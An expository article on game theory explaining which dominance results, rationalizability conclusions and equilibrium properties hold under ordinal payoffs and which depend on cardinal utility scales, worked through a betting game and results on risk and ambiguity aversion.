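# Ordinal and Cardinal Payoffs in Games: Which Solution Concepts and Dominance Results Depend on the Utility Scale

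## What the payoff numbers in a game stand for

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people choose and the result for each depends on what the others do. A game theorist describes such a situation by listing the players and their options, and by giving each player a number, called a payoff, for every combination of choices. Ordinal payoffs only rank the results, so a player with payoffs 1, 2 and 3 has the same preferences as one with payoffs 1, 2 and 300. Cardinal payoffs also represent how the player compares gambles over the results, so the gaps between the numbers matter. Only some of the standard conclusions about rational play hold under every change of the numbers that keeps their order.

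### A small game

A finite game in strategic form has a finite set of players and, for each player, a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' pure strategies. A two-player game fits in a table. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's. The row player's numbers below come from an example in *Game Theory* by Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025); the column player's numbers are added here to complete the game.

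| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 4, 1 |
| c | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| d | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| e | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

For the row player, each column is one pure strategy the opponent might choose. With three or more players, each column is a combination of pure strategies, one for each opponent.

A belief is a probability distribution over the columns. Suppose the row player thinks L has probability 3/4. Row a then has an expected payoff of 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 3.25, against 3 for d, 2 for c, 1.75 for b and 1 for e. Row a is the best reply to that belief, meaning that no other strategy has a higher expected payoff. If the row player is certain of L, a and d are both best replies, each with a payoff of 4. If the row player is certain of R, the only best reply is b.

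A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one's own pure strategies. Tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b, for instance, has an expected payoff of 2.5 in either column. Mixing never does better than the best pure strategy against a given belief, because the mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its parts. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito therefore hold that people who maximise expected payoff do not randomise, but they keep mixed strategies as an indispensable tool of analysis.

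A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. The game in the table has two in pure strategies, (a, L) and (b, R). It also has equilibria in mixed strategies, including one in which each player tosses a fair coin, the row player to choose between a and b and the column player to choose between L and R.

### Payoffs as a ranking

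Payoffs represent how a player ranks the outcomes, not amounts of money, even when only money is at stake. Bonanno (2015) illustrates this with the British television show *Golden Balls*, where two contestants, here Sarah and Steven, secretly choose to split or to steal. If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant takes $100,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, stealing is never worse for her than splitting, and it is better if Steven splits. But if she likes the even split best of all, and would rather see Steven get the money than nobody, then splitting is better for her whatever Steven does. The rules of the show therefore don't define a game until each player's ranking of the outcomes is added.

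An ordinal payoff function is any assignment of numbers to outcomes that gives a higher number to an outcome the player likes better and equal numbers to outcomes the player likes equally. In Bonanno's example, a diner named Alice has a utility of 10 for Mexican food and 5 for Japanese food. The numbers 100 and −25 would represent her preference equally well, so we can't infer from 10 and 5 that she likes Mexican food twice as much. In general, applying any strictly increasing function to all of a player's ordinal payoffs leaves the game unchanged.

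People use the word "ordinal" for two kinds of ranking that are easy to confuse. Ordinal payoffs in the sense just given rank all the cells of the table. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (Ham, 2011), for example, derives from each payoff function a preference relation over every combination of pure strategies. The second kind gives much less information, because it ranks a player's own strategies within each column and does not compare cells in different columns. In column L of the table, the row player ranks a and d highest, then c, then b and e. In column R, the order is b, then c, then a and e, then d. Such rankings are enough to find the best reply to a known column, and hence the Nash equilibria in pure strategies.

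Adding 10 to every payoff the row player gets in column R shows what the thinner reading leaves out. The order within each column stays the same. Before the change, c has the best worst case because it guarantees 2, while a could yield 1 and d could yield 0. After the change, a and d both guarantee 4, and c still guarantees only 2. The row player also goes from being indifferent between the two pure equilibria, (a, L) and (b, R), to preferring (b, R). A rule such as "choose the row with the best worst case" is therefore ordinal if the payoffs rank all the outcomes, but it is not well defined if they only rank strategies within each column.

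### Payoffs that rank gambles

Even a full ranking of the outcomes may not determine a player's choice when the player is unsure which column the opponent will choose. Bonanno (2015), in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, considers a player who gives the opponent's two strategies probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. One row then leads to outcome o₁ with probability 1/3 and o₂ with probability 2/3, while the other leads to o₃ and o₄ with the same probabilities. The player is now choosing between two gambles, and a ranking of the four outcomes does not in general determine a ranking of the gambles. For instance, if the player likes o₁ best and o₂ least, the ranking does not determine which row the player prefers.

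In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assume that a player can rank all gambles over the outcomes, not just the outcomes themselves. The ranking has to meet four conditions, which Ham lists as totality, transitivity, continuity and independence. Totality means that the player can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that a player who likes G at least as much as H, and H at least as much as K, likes G at least as much as K. Continuity means that if H lies between G and K in the ranking, then some mixture of G and K is exactly as good as H. This implies that no outcome is so bad that the player would refuse every small risk of it.

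Independence, the most demanding of the four, requires that the part two gambles share not affect the comparison between them. Suppose a player likes G at least as much as H. Then, for any third gamble K and any probability p, the player must like the gamble that gives G with probability p and K otherwise at least as much as the one that gives H with probability p and K otherwise.

If these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that there is a function U from outcomes to numbers such that the player prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble with outcomes o₁, …, oₘ and probabilities p₁, …, pₘ is p₁U(o₁) + … + pₘU(oₘ). The values of U at the outcomes are called von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, or cardinal payoffs.

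The theorem lets us predict some of a person's choices from others. In an example from Bonanno's textbook, Susan prefers a gamble with a 25% chance of o₂ and a 75% chance of o₃ to one with a 20% chance of o₁ and an 80% chance of o₃. If a, b and c are her utilities for o₁, o₂ and o₃, this preference means that 0.25b + 0.75c > 0.2a + 0.8c, which simplifies to b > 0.8a + 0.2c. So we can predict, without knowing any of her utilities, that she also prefers o₂ for certain to a gamble with an 80% chance of o₁ and a 20% chance of o₃.

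The function U is not unique. Multiplying all of a player's utilities by one positive number and adding a constant, which game theorists call a positive affine change, leaves the ranking of gambles the same. Bonanno proves that no other change does. Take two non-constant utility functions, U and V, for the same player, and rescale each so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Suppose they still differ at some outcome o, with U(o) = p and V(o) smaller than p. A gamble that leads to the best outcome with probability p and to the worst otherwise has expected utility p under both functions. Under U the player is indifferent between o and the gamble, but under V the player prefers the gamble, so the two functions cannot represent the same player. The rescaled functions must therefore be identical, which means that the originals differed only by a positive affine change.

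If a player's worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, then an outcome has utility p when the player is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

An example with three outcomes shows the difference between the two readings. One player has utilities 0, 1 and 2 for a bad, a middling and a good outcome, and another has 0, 1.9 and 2, so they rank the outcomes identically. Each can choose between the middling outcome for sure and a coin toss between bad and good. If the coin is fair, the toss has an expected utility of 1 for both players, so the first is indifferent and the second takes the middling outcome. If the coin is loaded to give the good outcome 60% of the time, the expected utility of the toss rises to 1.2, so the first player chooses the toss while the second still takes the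 middling outcome. The second player would prefer the toss only if the chance of the good outcome were above 95%.

Bonanno writes in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* that the step from ordinal to cardinal payoffs "is not an innocuous move", and gives two reasons. It assumes much more about each player's own preferences. It also assumes that each player knows how the others feel about every possible risk, because game theorists usually take the game to be common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). Battigalli and colleagues concede that common knowledge of preferences is often far-fetched, but defend it as an idealisation that keeps the analysis simple. Early game theorists avoided part of the difficulty by treating payoffs as sums of money and players as indifferent to risk. Payoffs are now conventionally von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities,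 whatever the outcomes consist of.

### Dominance

One strategy strictly dominates another if its payoff is higher in every column. It weakly dominates the other if its payoff is never lower and is higher in at least one column, so strict dominance is a special case of weak dominance. The dominating strategy may be pure or mixed, giving four kinds of dominance. If it is mixed, its payoff in each column is an expected payoff.

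Three of the four kinds of dominance appear in the table. Row c strictly dominates e, with 2 against 1 in both columns. Row a weakly dominates d, because both give 4 in column L, while a gives 1 and d gives 0 in column R. No single row dominates c, but a fair coin toss between a and b strictly dominates it, with an expected payoff of 2.5 against 2 in each column. Weak dominance that only a mixture can achieve appears if the column player has a third strategy, S, against which every row gives a payoff of 3. The coin toss still gives more than c in L and R but the same in S, so it dominates c only weakly.

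Dominance by a pure strategy depends only on how a player ranks the outcomes. Bonanno's textbook restates both the strict and the weak version in terms of rankings, and each comparison is between two cells in the same column. Dominance by a mixed strategy requires cardinal payoffs, because it depends on averages that are meaningless for ordinal ones. For example, the coin toss beats c because the average of 4 and 1 is greater than 2.

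### Rationalizability and Pearce's lemma

Rationalizability, unlike dominance, is defined in terms of players' beliefs. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and David Pearce, working independently, asked which strategies a player could choose if all that everyone knows is the game and that everyone is rational, meaning that each player chooses a best reply to some probabilistic belief about the others. To find these strategies, one first removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief. The players can foresee this, so their beliefs should now give positive probability only to the strategies that are left, and some of these may no longer be best replies to any such belief. One removes those too, and continues until no more can be removed. The strategies that remain are called rationalizable.

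Battigalli and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two friends, Rowena and Colin, who choose separately between a Bach, a Stravinsky and a Chopin concert. Colin hates Chopin, which gives him 0 whatever Rowena does, while Stravinsky always gives him at least 2, so Chopin is never a best reply for him. Rowena would get 5 from hearing Chopin with Colin but only 1 from hearing it alone, so once she realises that he will not be there, Chopin gives her 1 for certain. Bach gives her 4 if Colin is there and 0 if not, and Stravinsky gives her 3 if he is there and 0 if not. Whatever probabilities she assigns to Colin's two remaining options, at least one of these concerts has an expected payoff of 12/7 or more, so she drops Chopin as well. The procedure eliminates nothing else, which leaves the friends with an unsolved coordination problem. Rowena's decision depends on cardinal payoffs, because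 neither Bach nor Stravinsky is better for her than Chopin against both of Colin's remaining options.

With three or more players, one has to decide whether a belief may treat the opponents' choices as correlated, for example by holding that two opponents will probably both do one thing or both do another. Bernheim raised this question in his original paper. Battigalli and colleagues allow correlation, and the results that follow depend on it when there are more than two players. Point-rationalizability is a stricter notion that allows only beliefs that are certain of a single column. It requires no averaging, so a ranking of the payoffs within each column is enough to find it.

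Dominance and best replies turn out to be two descriptions of the same thing. The result usually goes by the name of Pearce's lemma, though Battigalli and colleagues also credit the statistician Abraham Wald. In a finite game:

- a pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates a given pure strategy exactly when the given strategy is a best reply to no belief;
- a pure or mixed strategy weakly dominates a given pure strategy exactly when the given strategy is a best reply to no belief that gives every column positive probability.

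In the table, neither row c nor row e is a best reply to any belief, and these are the only two strictly dominated rows. Row d is a best reply only if the row player is certain of L. If the player has any doubt, row a is better, which is consistent with a weakly dominating d. Adding column S, where all rows tie, makes row c a best reply for a player who is certain of S, but not for one who gives L or R any chance.

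The lemma has to include mixed strategies because no pure strategy dominates row c, yet no belief justifies choosing it. It also follows from the lemma, as Pearce showed, that the rationalizable strategies are exactly those that remain after repeatedly removing every strategy that a pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates. Rationalizability therefore depends on the utility scale wherever this kind of dominance does.

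## How mixing makes dominance depend on payoff sizes

A game with only three rows and two columns is enough to show how much can turn on the utility scale. It builds on an example by Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, about someone who can bet on Argentina to win the World Cup, bet on Germany, or not bet. Winning the bet pays 2, losing it pays 0, and not betting pays γ whoever wins, where γ is a number between 0 and 2. To turn this decision into a game, we can replace the football match with an opponent, Column, who has preferences of his own:

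| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| B | γ, 0 | γ, 1 |

For Row, T is a bet that Column will choose L, M is a bet that he will choose R, and B is the safe option. Column does better with L if Row plays T or M, and better with R if she plays B.

For every γ strictly between 0 and 2, Row likes winning best, the safe payoff next and losing least, so all these values of γ describe the same game if the payoffs are ordinal. If the payoffs are cardinal, γ measures Row's attitude to risk. A bet that wins with probability p has an expected payoff of 2p, so she prefers it to the safe option only if p is greater than γ/2. With γ = 0.8 she takes any bet with a better than 40% chance of winning, and with γ = 1.4 the chance must be better than 70%.

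### Which strategies dominate B

No pure strategy dominates B, strictly or weakly. T has a higher payoff than B in column L but a lower one in column R, and the reverse is true of M. Nothing dominates T or M either, because each is the only strategy with a payoff of 2 in one of the columns. These comparisons use only the ranking of payoffs, so they hold for every γ.

Suppose that Row chooses T with probability q and M otherwise. Her expected payoff is 2q if Column chooses L and 2(1 − q) if he chooses R. The mixture strictly dominates B if both payoffs are greater than γ, which requires q to be between γ/2 and 1 − γ/2. Such a q exists exactly when γ is less than 1. In that case q = 1/2 always works, because it gives Row an expected payoff of 1 in both columns. With γ = 0.8, any q between 0.4 and 0.6 works.

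If γ is 1 or more, no mixture strictly dominates B. A mixture of T and M has payoffs that add up to 2 across the two columns, and B's add up to 2γ, which is at least 2, so the mixture can't be better than B in both columns. Including B in the mixture doesn't help, because the mixture then beats B in a column only if its T and M part does.

The coin toss therefore dominates B at γ = 0.8, and nothing dominates B at γ = 1.4, although Row ranks the six cells the same way in both cases. If she switches from B to the coin toss, she has an even chance of gaining 2 − γ or losing γ in either column. The ranking implies that both amounts are positive, but not which is larger. As Gafarov and Salcedo put it, mixed strategies "introduce risk of their own", and at γ = 1.4 Row dislikes this risk enough to prefer B.

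The role of γ is easier to see on a graph that shows each of Row's strategies as a point, with its payoff in column L on the horizontal axis and its payoff in column R on the vertical axis. T is at (2, 0), M is at (0, 2), and their mixtures form the straight line between them. B is at (γ, γ), which is on this line when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, B lies below the line, and the mixtures that dominate it are the points on the line that are both higher than B and further to the right. When γ is above 1, B lies above the line, and no mixture of T and M dominates it. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) uses similar graphs for a game with payoffs half as large, in which the strategy corresponding to B gives 0.4 or 0.7. Halving every payoff is a positive affine change, so these two cases are equivalent to γ = 0.8 and γ = 1.4.

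### What happens once B is gone

Suppose γ is below 1, so a rational Row doesn't choose B. Whichever bet she makes, T or M, Column gets 1 from L and 0 from R, so L strictly dominates R. Once R is eliminated, Row gets 2 from T and 0 from M, so T strictly dominates M, and only (T, L) remains.

The size of γ matters only for removing B. Pure strategies dominate R and M in the later rounds, so a ranking is enough there. But those rounds can't begin until B has been removed, so Column's choice depends on Row's attitude to risk even though his own payoffs are fixed. In a similar example in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes chapter *Rationalizability*, the second player has to think it very likely that the first is rational and has the payoffs in the table. In the betting game, we can say exactly how likely. Column's expected payoff is the probability that Row bets if he chooses L, and the probability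 that she plays safe if he chooses R, so he prefers L as long as he thinks she is more likely to bet than not. If he knew only that Row is rational and how she ranks the outcomes, he would have no particular reason to think so.

If γ is above 1, no strategy can be removed. T is a best reply to L, M is a best reply to R, and B is a best reply if Row thinks L and R are equally likely, since T and M then each have an expected payoff of 1. For Column, L is a best reply to T and to M, and R is a best reply to B, so all five strategies are rationalizable.

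M shows how changing one strategy's payoff can affect another strategy. If γ is above 1, Row can justify betting on R by reasoning that Column will choose R because he expects her to play safe. He could expect this if he thinks she has no idea what he will do. If γ is below 1, a rational Row who has no idea what Column will do would rather bet than play safe. Column then has no good reason to choose R, so Row has no good reason to bet on it.

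As γ falls below 1, the set of rationalizable outcomes thus shrinks from all six cells to one. This fits Weinstein's (2016) general result, in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, that the rationalizable set grows as players become more risk-averse. But (T, L) is the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium at every value of γ.

### The same result from Row's beliefs

By the lemma in Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), B should be a best reply to some belief exactly when no strategy strictly dominates it. To check this, let p be the probability that Row assigns to L. Her expected payoff is 2p from T, 2(1 − p) from M and γ from B. The better of T and M gives her at least 1, and exactly 1 only when p is 1/2. So if γ is below 1, then for every p, T or M has a higher expected payoff than B. If γ is 1 or more, B is a best reply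 whenever p is in the range from 1 − γ/2 to γ/2, inclusive.

| γ | Probability of T in a mixture that strictly dominates B | Probability of L at which B is a best reply | Rationalizable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | between 0.4 and 0.6 | none | T, L |
| 1 | none | 0.5 | T, M, B, L, R |
| 1.4 | none | 0.3 to 0.7 | T, M, B, L, R |

At γ = 1 the coin toss pays the same as B in both columns. Cheng and Börgers call a strategy redundant if some mixture of the others duplicates it in this way. They prove that a strategy is the only best reply to some belief if and only if it is not redundant and no mixture weakly dominates it. At γ = 1, B is a best reply only if p is 1/2, and then T and M are just as good. B is still rationalizable, but Row would lose nothing by ignoring it.

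The betting game also shows why the lemma is true. Let D(q, p) be the amount that Row expects to gain, if she gives L probability p, by playing the mixture with weight q on T instead of B:

D(q, p) = 2qp + 2(1 − q)(1 − p) − γ.

If q = 1/2, this is 1 − γ whatever p is, so the coin toss guarantees Row a gain of 1 − γ. If p = 1/2, it is again 1 − γ whatever q is, so no mixture can guarantee her more. If γ < 1, the coin toss strictly dominates B. If γ ≥ 1 and Row thinks L and R are equally likely, no mixture of T and M is better than B, so B is a best reply to that belief.

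Battigalli (2026) uses the same idea in *Justifiability and Dominance* to prove the lemma for every finite game. The first step is to calculate each mixture's smallest gain over the given strategy in any column, and take the largest of these values. The second is to calculate the largest expected gain that any mixture offers under each belief, and take the smallest of these values. The two results are equal by von Neumann's maxmin theorem. If they are positive, some mixture strictly dominates the strategy. Otherwise, the strategy is a best reply to some belief.

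### The weak version

Weak dominance by a mixture depends on γ in the same way. Give Column a third strategy, S, against which Row gets 0 whatever she does. Her payoffs are now:

| | L | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | γ | γ | 0 |

Every γ strictly between 0 and 2 still gives the same ranking of all the cells. If every row's payoff in column S were 1, the ranking would depend on γ, because B's payoff in L and R would be lower than the payoffs in S when γ is below 1 and higher when γ is above 1.

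Nothing strictly dominates B, whatever γ is, because no strategy pays more than 0 in column S. Neither T nor M weakly dominates B, because each pays less than B in one column. But the coin toss between them pays 1, 1 and 0 in columns L, R and S, while B pays γ, γ and 0, so the coin toss weakly dominates B if γ is below 1. If γ is 1 or more, no mixture does. A mixture of T and M would have to pay at least γ in both L and R, and more than γ in one of them. Its payoffs in those columns would then add up to more than 2γ, which is at least 2, but they always add up to exactly 2.

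We reach the same answer by considering Row's beliefs. If she is certain of S, all her strategies pay 0, so B is a best reply. Suppose instead that she gives every column positive probability, which game theorists have interpreted as a sign of caution, as Cheng and Börgers note. If L has probability x and R has probability y, then T is worth 2x, M is worth 2y and B is worth γ(x + y). The larger of 2x and 2y is at least x + y, so T or M is better than B whenever γ is below 1. If γ is 1 or more, B is a best reply to any such belief with x = y.

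Weak dominance by a pure strategy, however, depends only on the ranking of payoffs. Suppose Row has a fourth strategy, N, that gives γ in column L and 0 in the other two. B weakly dominates N for every γ between 0 and 2, because B gives the same payoff as N in L and S and a higher one in R. The scale matters only when we average the payoffs of T and M, because γ can be above or below that average without changing the ranking.

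### Players who never randomise

People rarely toss a coin to make an important decision. If Row always chooses T, M or B outright, it may seem irrelevant that a coin toss between T and M would be better than B. Many game theorists accept that players don't randomize. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) adopts the view that each player chooses a definite action, and that a mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about that action.

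But Row still has to act without knowing what Column will do. Suppose that γ is 0.8 and she thinks L has a probability of 0.55. Her expected payoffs are then 1.1 from T, 0.9 from M and 0.8 from B, so she should choose T. She has used probabilities to average her payoffs, even though she has not randomised, and her conclusion depends on γ. With γ = 1.4 and the same belief, she should choose B.

The coin toss is a quick way to prove that B is a mistake at γ = 0.8 whatever Row believes. The toss has a payoff of 1 in both columns, so its expected payoff is 1 under every belief. This is also the average of the expected payoffs of T and M, so at least one of them has an expected payoff of 1 or more, and Row can choose that one instead of B.

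Replacing mixed strategies with beliefs doesn't make the theory less demanding. Hillas and Samet (2020) point out in *Dominance rationality* that both sides of Pearce's equivalence involve probabilities, but of different kinds. A mixed strategy requires only a roulette wheel, whereas deriving subjective probabilities requires a more elaborate theory, such as Leonard Savage's (1954).

Row's choice doesn't depend on the size of γ only if she doesn't average payoffs. If she is always certain what Column will do, she never chooses B, because T is better against L and M is better against R. Column's best reply to both T and M is L, and Row's best reply to L is T, so only (T, L) is point-rationalizable, whatever γ is. But if Row chooses the pure strategy with the best worst case, she always chooses B, because it guarantees her γ, while either T or M could leave her with 0.

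## Payoff changes that preserve, enlarge or shrink the undominated set

Raising γ from 0.8 to 1.4 in the betting game doesn't change Row's ranking of the outcomes, but B is no longer dominated. Many other payoff changes have no effect on dominance, including some that would alter a player's preferences over gambles. The possible effects of a change depend on whether it preserves the relative sizes of payoff differences or only the order of the payoffs, and on whether it is the same in every column.

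### Five kinds of payoff change

In the table below, u is any of the row player's payoffs. The numbers a and a_c are positive, b and b_c can be any numbers, and f and f_c are strictly increasing functions. The subscript c marks numbers and functions that can vary from column to column. Pure maximin is the rule of choosing the pure strategy with the highest worst-case payoff.

| Change | New payoff | Best replies to each belief, and mixed equilibria | Mixed dominance | Pure dominance | Pure maximin |
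|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive affine change | a·u + b | same | same | same | same |
| A common scale, plus an amount for each column | a·u + b_c | same | same | same | can change |
| A separate positive affine change in each column | a_c·u + b_c | can change | same | same | can change |
| One increasing change | f(u) | can change | can change | same | same |
| A separate increasing change in each column | f_c(u) | can change | can change | same | can change |

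All five kinds of payoff change preserve pure dominance, which depends only on how payoffs in the same column compare. A strictly increasing function keeps the higher of two payoffs higher and keeps equal payoffs equal.

Applying a single increasing function to all the row player's payoffs leaves the pure maximin rows unchanged, because each row's worst payoff is still its worst and these worst payoffs stay in the same order. Adding an amount that varies by column may change the maximin rows. In the five-row game at the start, adding 10 to the row player's payoffs in column R changed them from c to a and d. This addition is also a separate affine change and a separate increasing change, so those kinds of change may alter the maximin rows too.

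For mixed dominance, suppose that a mixture gives each row x the weight σ(x). The weights add up to 1, so after an affine change in column c the mixture's expected payoff is

Σ σ(x)(a_c·u(x, c) + b_c) = a_c·Σ σ(x)u(x, c) + b_c.

The mixture's payoff thus undergoes the same increasing change as any single row's payoff, so whichever was higher in that column remains higher. Increasing changes that are not affine may not preserve this order, as the betting game shows.

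A player's best replies depend on expected payoff differences between rows. If her belief gives column c probability p(c), the expected advantage of row x over row y is Σ p(c)(u(x, c) − u(y, c)). Adding the same amount to every payoff in a column leaves this sum unchanged, and multiplying all her payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its sign. Suppose Row gets a bonus whenever her opponent chooses R, whichever row she plays. She may now hope for R, but she can't influence the bonus, so it gives her no reason to choose differently.

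Scaling the columns separately can change both best replies and mixed equilibria:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, Row plays U and D with probability 1/2 each, and Column plays L with probability 1/3, which makes Row indifferent between U and D. If Row's payoff of 2 rises to 3, Column must play L with probability 1/4 to keep her indifferent. This change multiplies Row's payoffs in column L by 1.5 and leaves those in column R unchanged, so it is a separate affine change in each column. It is also a single increasing change that takes 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 3. The example therefore proves the negative entries for both kinds of change.

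A formula in *How to Make an Action Better* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2024) covers every two-column case of this kind. If U is better than D by g in column L, and D is better than U by h in column R, the player prefers U as long as the probability of R is no more than g/(g + h). This threshold depends only on the ratio of g to h, which changes when the two columns are rescaled separately. The formula also helps to explain why so little follows from knowing only that a person's utility increases with money. Pease and Whitmeyer show that, if nothing else is known about the utility function, changing an action's monetary rewards is sure to make it more attractive relative to an alternative only if the new action is at least as good as the old one in every column, or at least as good as the alternative in every column.

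Multiplying the payoffs in each column c by a separate positive factor a_c can change which beliefs support a row, but not whether some belief supports it. If a row was a best reply to p, it is now a best reply to the belief with probabilities proportional to p(c)/a_c. In the example, odds of 1 to 2 on L become odds of 1 to 3. The rationalizable strategies therefore stay the same.

In a two-player game, the equilibria also use the same strategies as before, and only the probabilities change. Column can adjust his mixed strategy as above because he is indifferent between the strategies in it. With three or more players, opponents may be unable to produce the adjusted probabilities by randomising independently.

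### Pratt's theorem

Transforming payoffs by an increasing function that is not affine can add strategies to the undominated set or remove them, depending on how the function curves. A function is concave if its value at any weighted average of two numbers is at least the same weighted average of its values at those numbers, and convex if it is at most that average. The square root is concave, squaring is convex, and an affine function is both.

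Economists call one person more risk-averse than another if the second would accept every gamble that the first prefers to a sure outcome. John Pratt's theorem of 1964 translates this into a condition on utilities. Suppose that u and v are two people's utility functions over the same outcomes. The person with utility v is more risk-averse exactly when v = f(u) for some concave and strictly increasing f. This is equivalent to saying that both people rank the outcomes in the same way and that, for any outcomes x, y and z in ascending order,

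(v(z) − v(y)) / (v(y) − v(x)) ≤ (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(y) − u(x)).

Each side is the ratio of what the person could gain to what they could lose by giving up y for a gamble between x and z. In the betting game the ratio is (2 − γ)/γ, which falls from 1.5 to about 0.43 as γ rises from 0.8 to 1.4.

Economists nearly always state the theorem for sums of money, but it holds for outcomes of any kind. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) include a proof in *Outside options and risk attitude* because they could not find a complete one in the literature.

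### Why concave changes enlarge the set

Concave changes can only enlarge the undominated set, and convex changes can only shrink it. Weinstein and, independently, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, found that making a player more risk-averse enlarges the set when dominance is strict and the same function transforms the payoffs in every column. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2026), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, let the function vary by column, also cover weak dominance, and identify exactly which changes have these effects in every problem.

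The proof that convex changes shrink the set takes one line. Suppose that a mixture with weights σ strictly dominates row r, and that f is the convex, strictly increasing function for column c. Then

f(u(r, c)) < f(Σ σ(x)u(x, c)) ≤ Σ σ(x)f(u(x, c)).

The first inequality holds because f is strictly increasing, and the second because it is convex. The mixture therefore still dominates r after the change.

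If f is concave, any mixture σ that dominates r after the change satisfies f(u(r, c)) < Σ σ(x)f(u(x, c)) ≤ f(Σ σ(x)u(x, c)) for every column c, so it already dominated r before the change. A concave change can therefore remove dominance but not create it. The proof for weak dominance is the same, except that the first inequality needs to be strict in only one column.

Weinstein found that the rationalizable set also grows when every player becomes more risk-averse. The set grows because more of the opponents' strategies survive each round of removal, which lets players hold more beliefs about them.

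Greater risk aversion never eliminates a risky strategy, which may seem odd. Battigalli and colleagues explain why with a smaller version of the betting game, in which a winning bet pays 1, a losing bet pays 0, and the safe action pays 1/3. The player's utility for an amount c is c^(1/θ), so a higher θ means more risk aversion. As before, the safe action is a best reply to some belief exactly when its utility is at least that of a fair coin toss between the bets. The coin toss has utility 1/2 here, and the safe action's utility, (1/3)^(1/θ), reaches 1/2 at θ = log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

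Risk aversion makes the bets harder to justify. At θ = 2, the player needs to be about 58% sure of winning, instead of 50%. But a player certain of winning will bet however risk-averse they are, so some belief always supports each bet.

This reasoning assumes that players can hold extreme beliefs. If a player can never be more than 90% sure of anything, then for θ above about 10.4 she prefers the safe action whatever she believes, so neither bet is a best reply.

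An outside option is a fallback that a person can take up after seeing how a choice has turned out. Curello and colleagues showed in 2025 that gaining an outside option always makes a person act as if less risk-averse, and that any decrease in risk aversion could have arisen in this way. Suppose that γ is 1.4 in the betting game and Row acquires a fallback worth 1. Her possible payoffs of 0, 1.4 and 2 become 1, 1.4 and 2. Subtracting 1 and doubling gives 0, 0.8 and 2, which is the game with γ = 0.8, so a coin toss between the two bets now dominates B. An outside option can thus make an undominated strategy dominated, but never the reverse, so a fallback we didn't know about can't explain why someone chose a dominated strategy.

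### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

Battigalli and colleagues prove a parallel result for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing which probabilities are correct. They use a criterion that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005. The player considers several probabilistic models and calculates each action's expected utility under each one. She then applies an increasing function φ to these expected utilities and averages the results, weighting each model by how likely she finds it. If φ is concave, she dislikes actions whose expected utility varies a lot between models.

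We can treat this as an ordinary decision problem in which each column is a model and each payoff is φ of an expected utility. Greater ambiguity aversion is then another concave change, so it also enlarges the set of actions that are a best reply to some belief. If the player in the example above is risk-neutral and has two models, with a different bet certain to win under each, then raising her ambiguity aversion makes the safe action a best reply at the same threshold, log₂ 3.

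The result doesn't hold for every form of ambiguity aversion. Under a maxmin criterion, a player judges an action by its lowest expected utility across the models she considers possible. Suppose we add a fourth action that pays 2/7 if the first bet would win and 6/7 if the second would. An ambiguity-neutral player who thinks the two bets equally likely to win chooses this action, because its expected payoff is 4/7, compared with 1/2 from either bet and 1/3 from the safe action. A maxmin player never chooses it. If she considers both models possible, the safe action guarantees her 1/3, while the fourth action guarantees only 2/7. If she is certain of one model, she can get 1 by betting.

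### Why no other changes will do

To see why concavity is necessary, suppose that the same function f applies in every column and is increasing but not concave. By a theorem of the mathematician Wacław Sierpiński, there must be two payoffs, h and l, such that the average of f(h) and f(l) is greater than f(m), where m is the midpoint between h and l. Curello and colleagues use these payoffs to construct a problem with three rows:

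| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| x | h | l |
| y | l | h |
| z | m | m |

Each row's payoffs add up to h + l, so any mixture that does better than z in one column does worse in the other, and nothing dominates z, even weakly. After the change, a coin toss between x and y has an expected payoff above f(m) in both columns, so it strictly dominates z.

For example, cubing every payoff can make z dominated. If h = 2 and l = 0, the coin toss and z both give 1 before cubing. Afterwards the toss gives 4 and z still gives 1, so the toss dominates z. With negative payoffs, cubing can have the opposite effect. If x gives 0 and −2, y gives −2 and 0, and z gives −1.1 in both columns, the toss gives −1 and dominates z. After cubing, the toss gives −4 and z gives about −1.33, so z is undominated.

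A similar construction works when the two columns have different functions and only one of the functions fails to be concave. In the column with the concave function, we can choose two payoffs so close together that the function is almost straight between them. Tilting the mixture slightly towards the row that is better in that column then makes the mixture dominate z.

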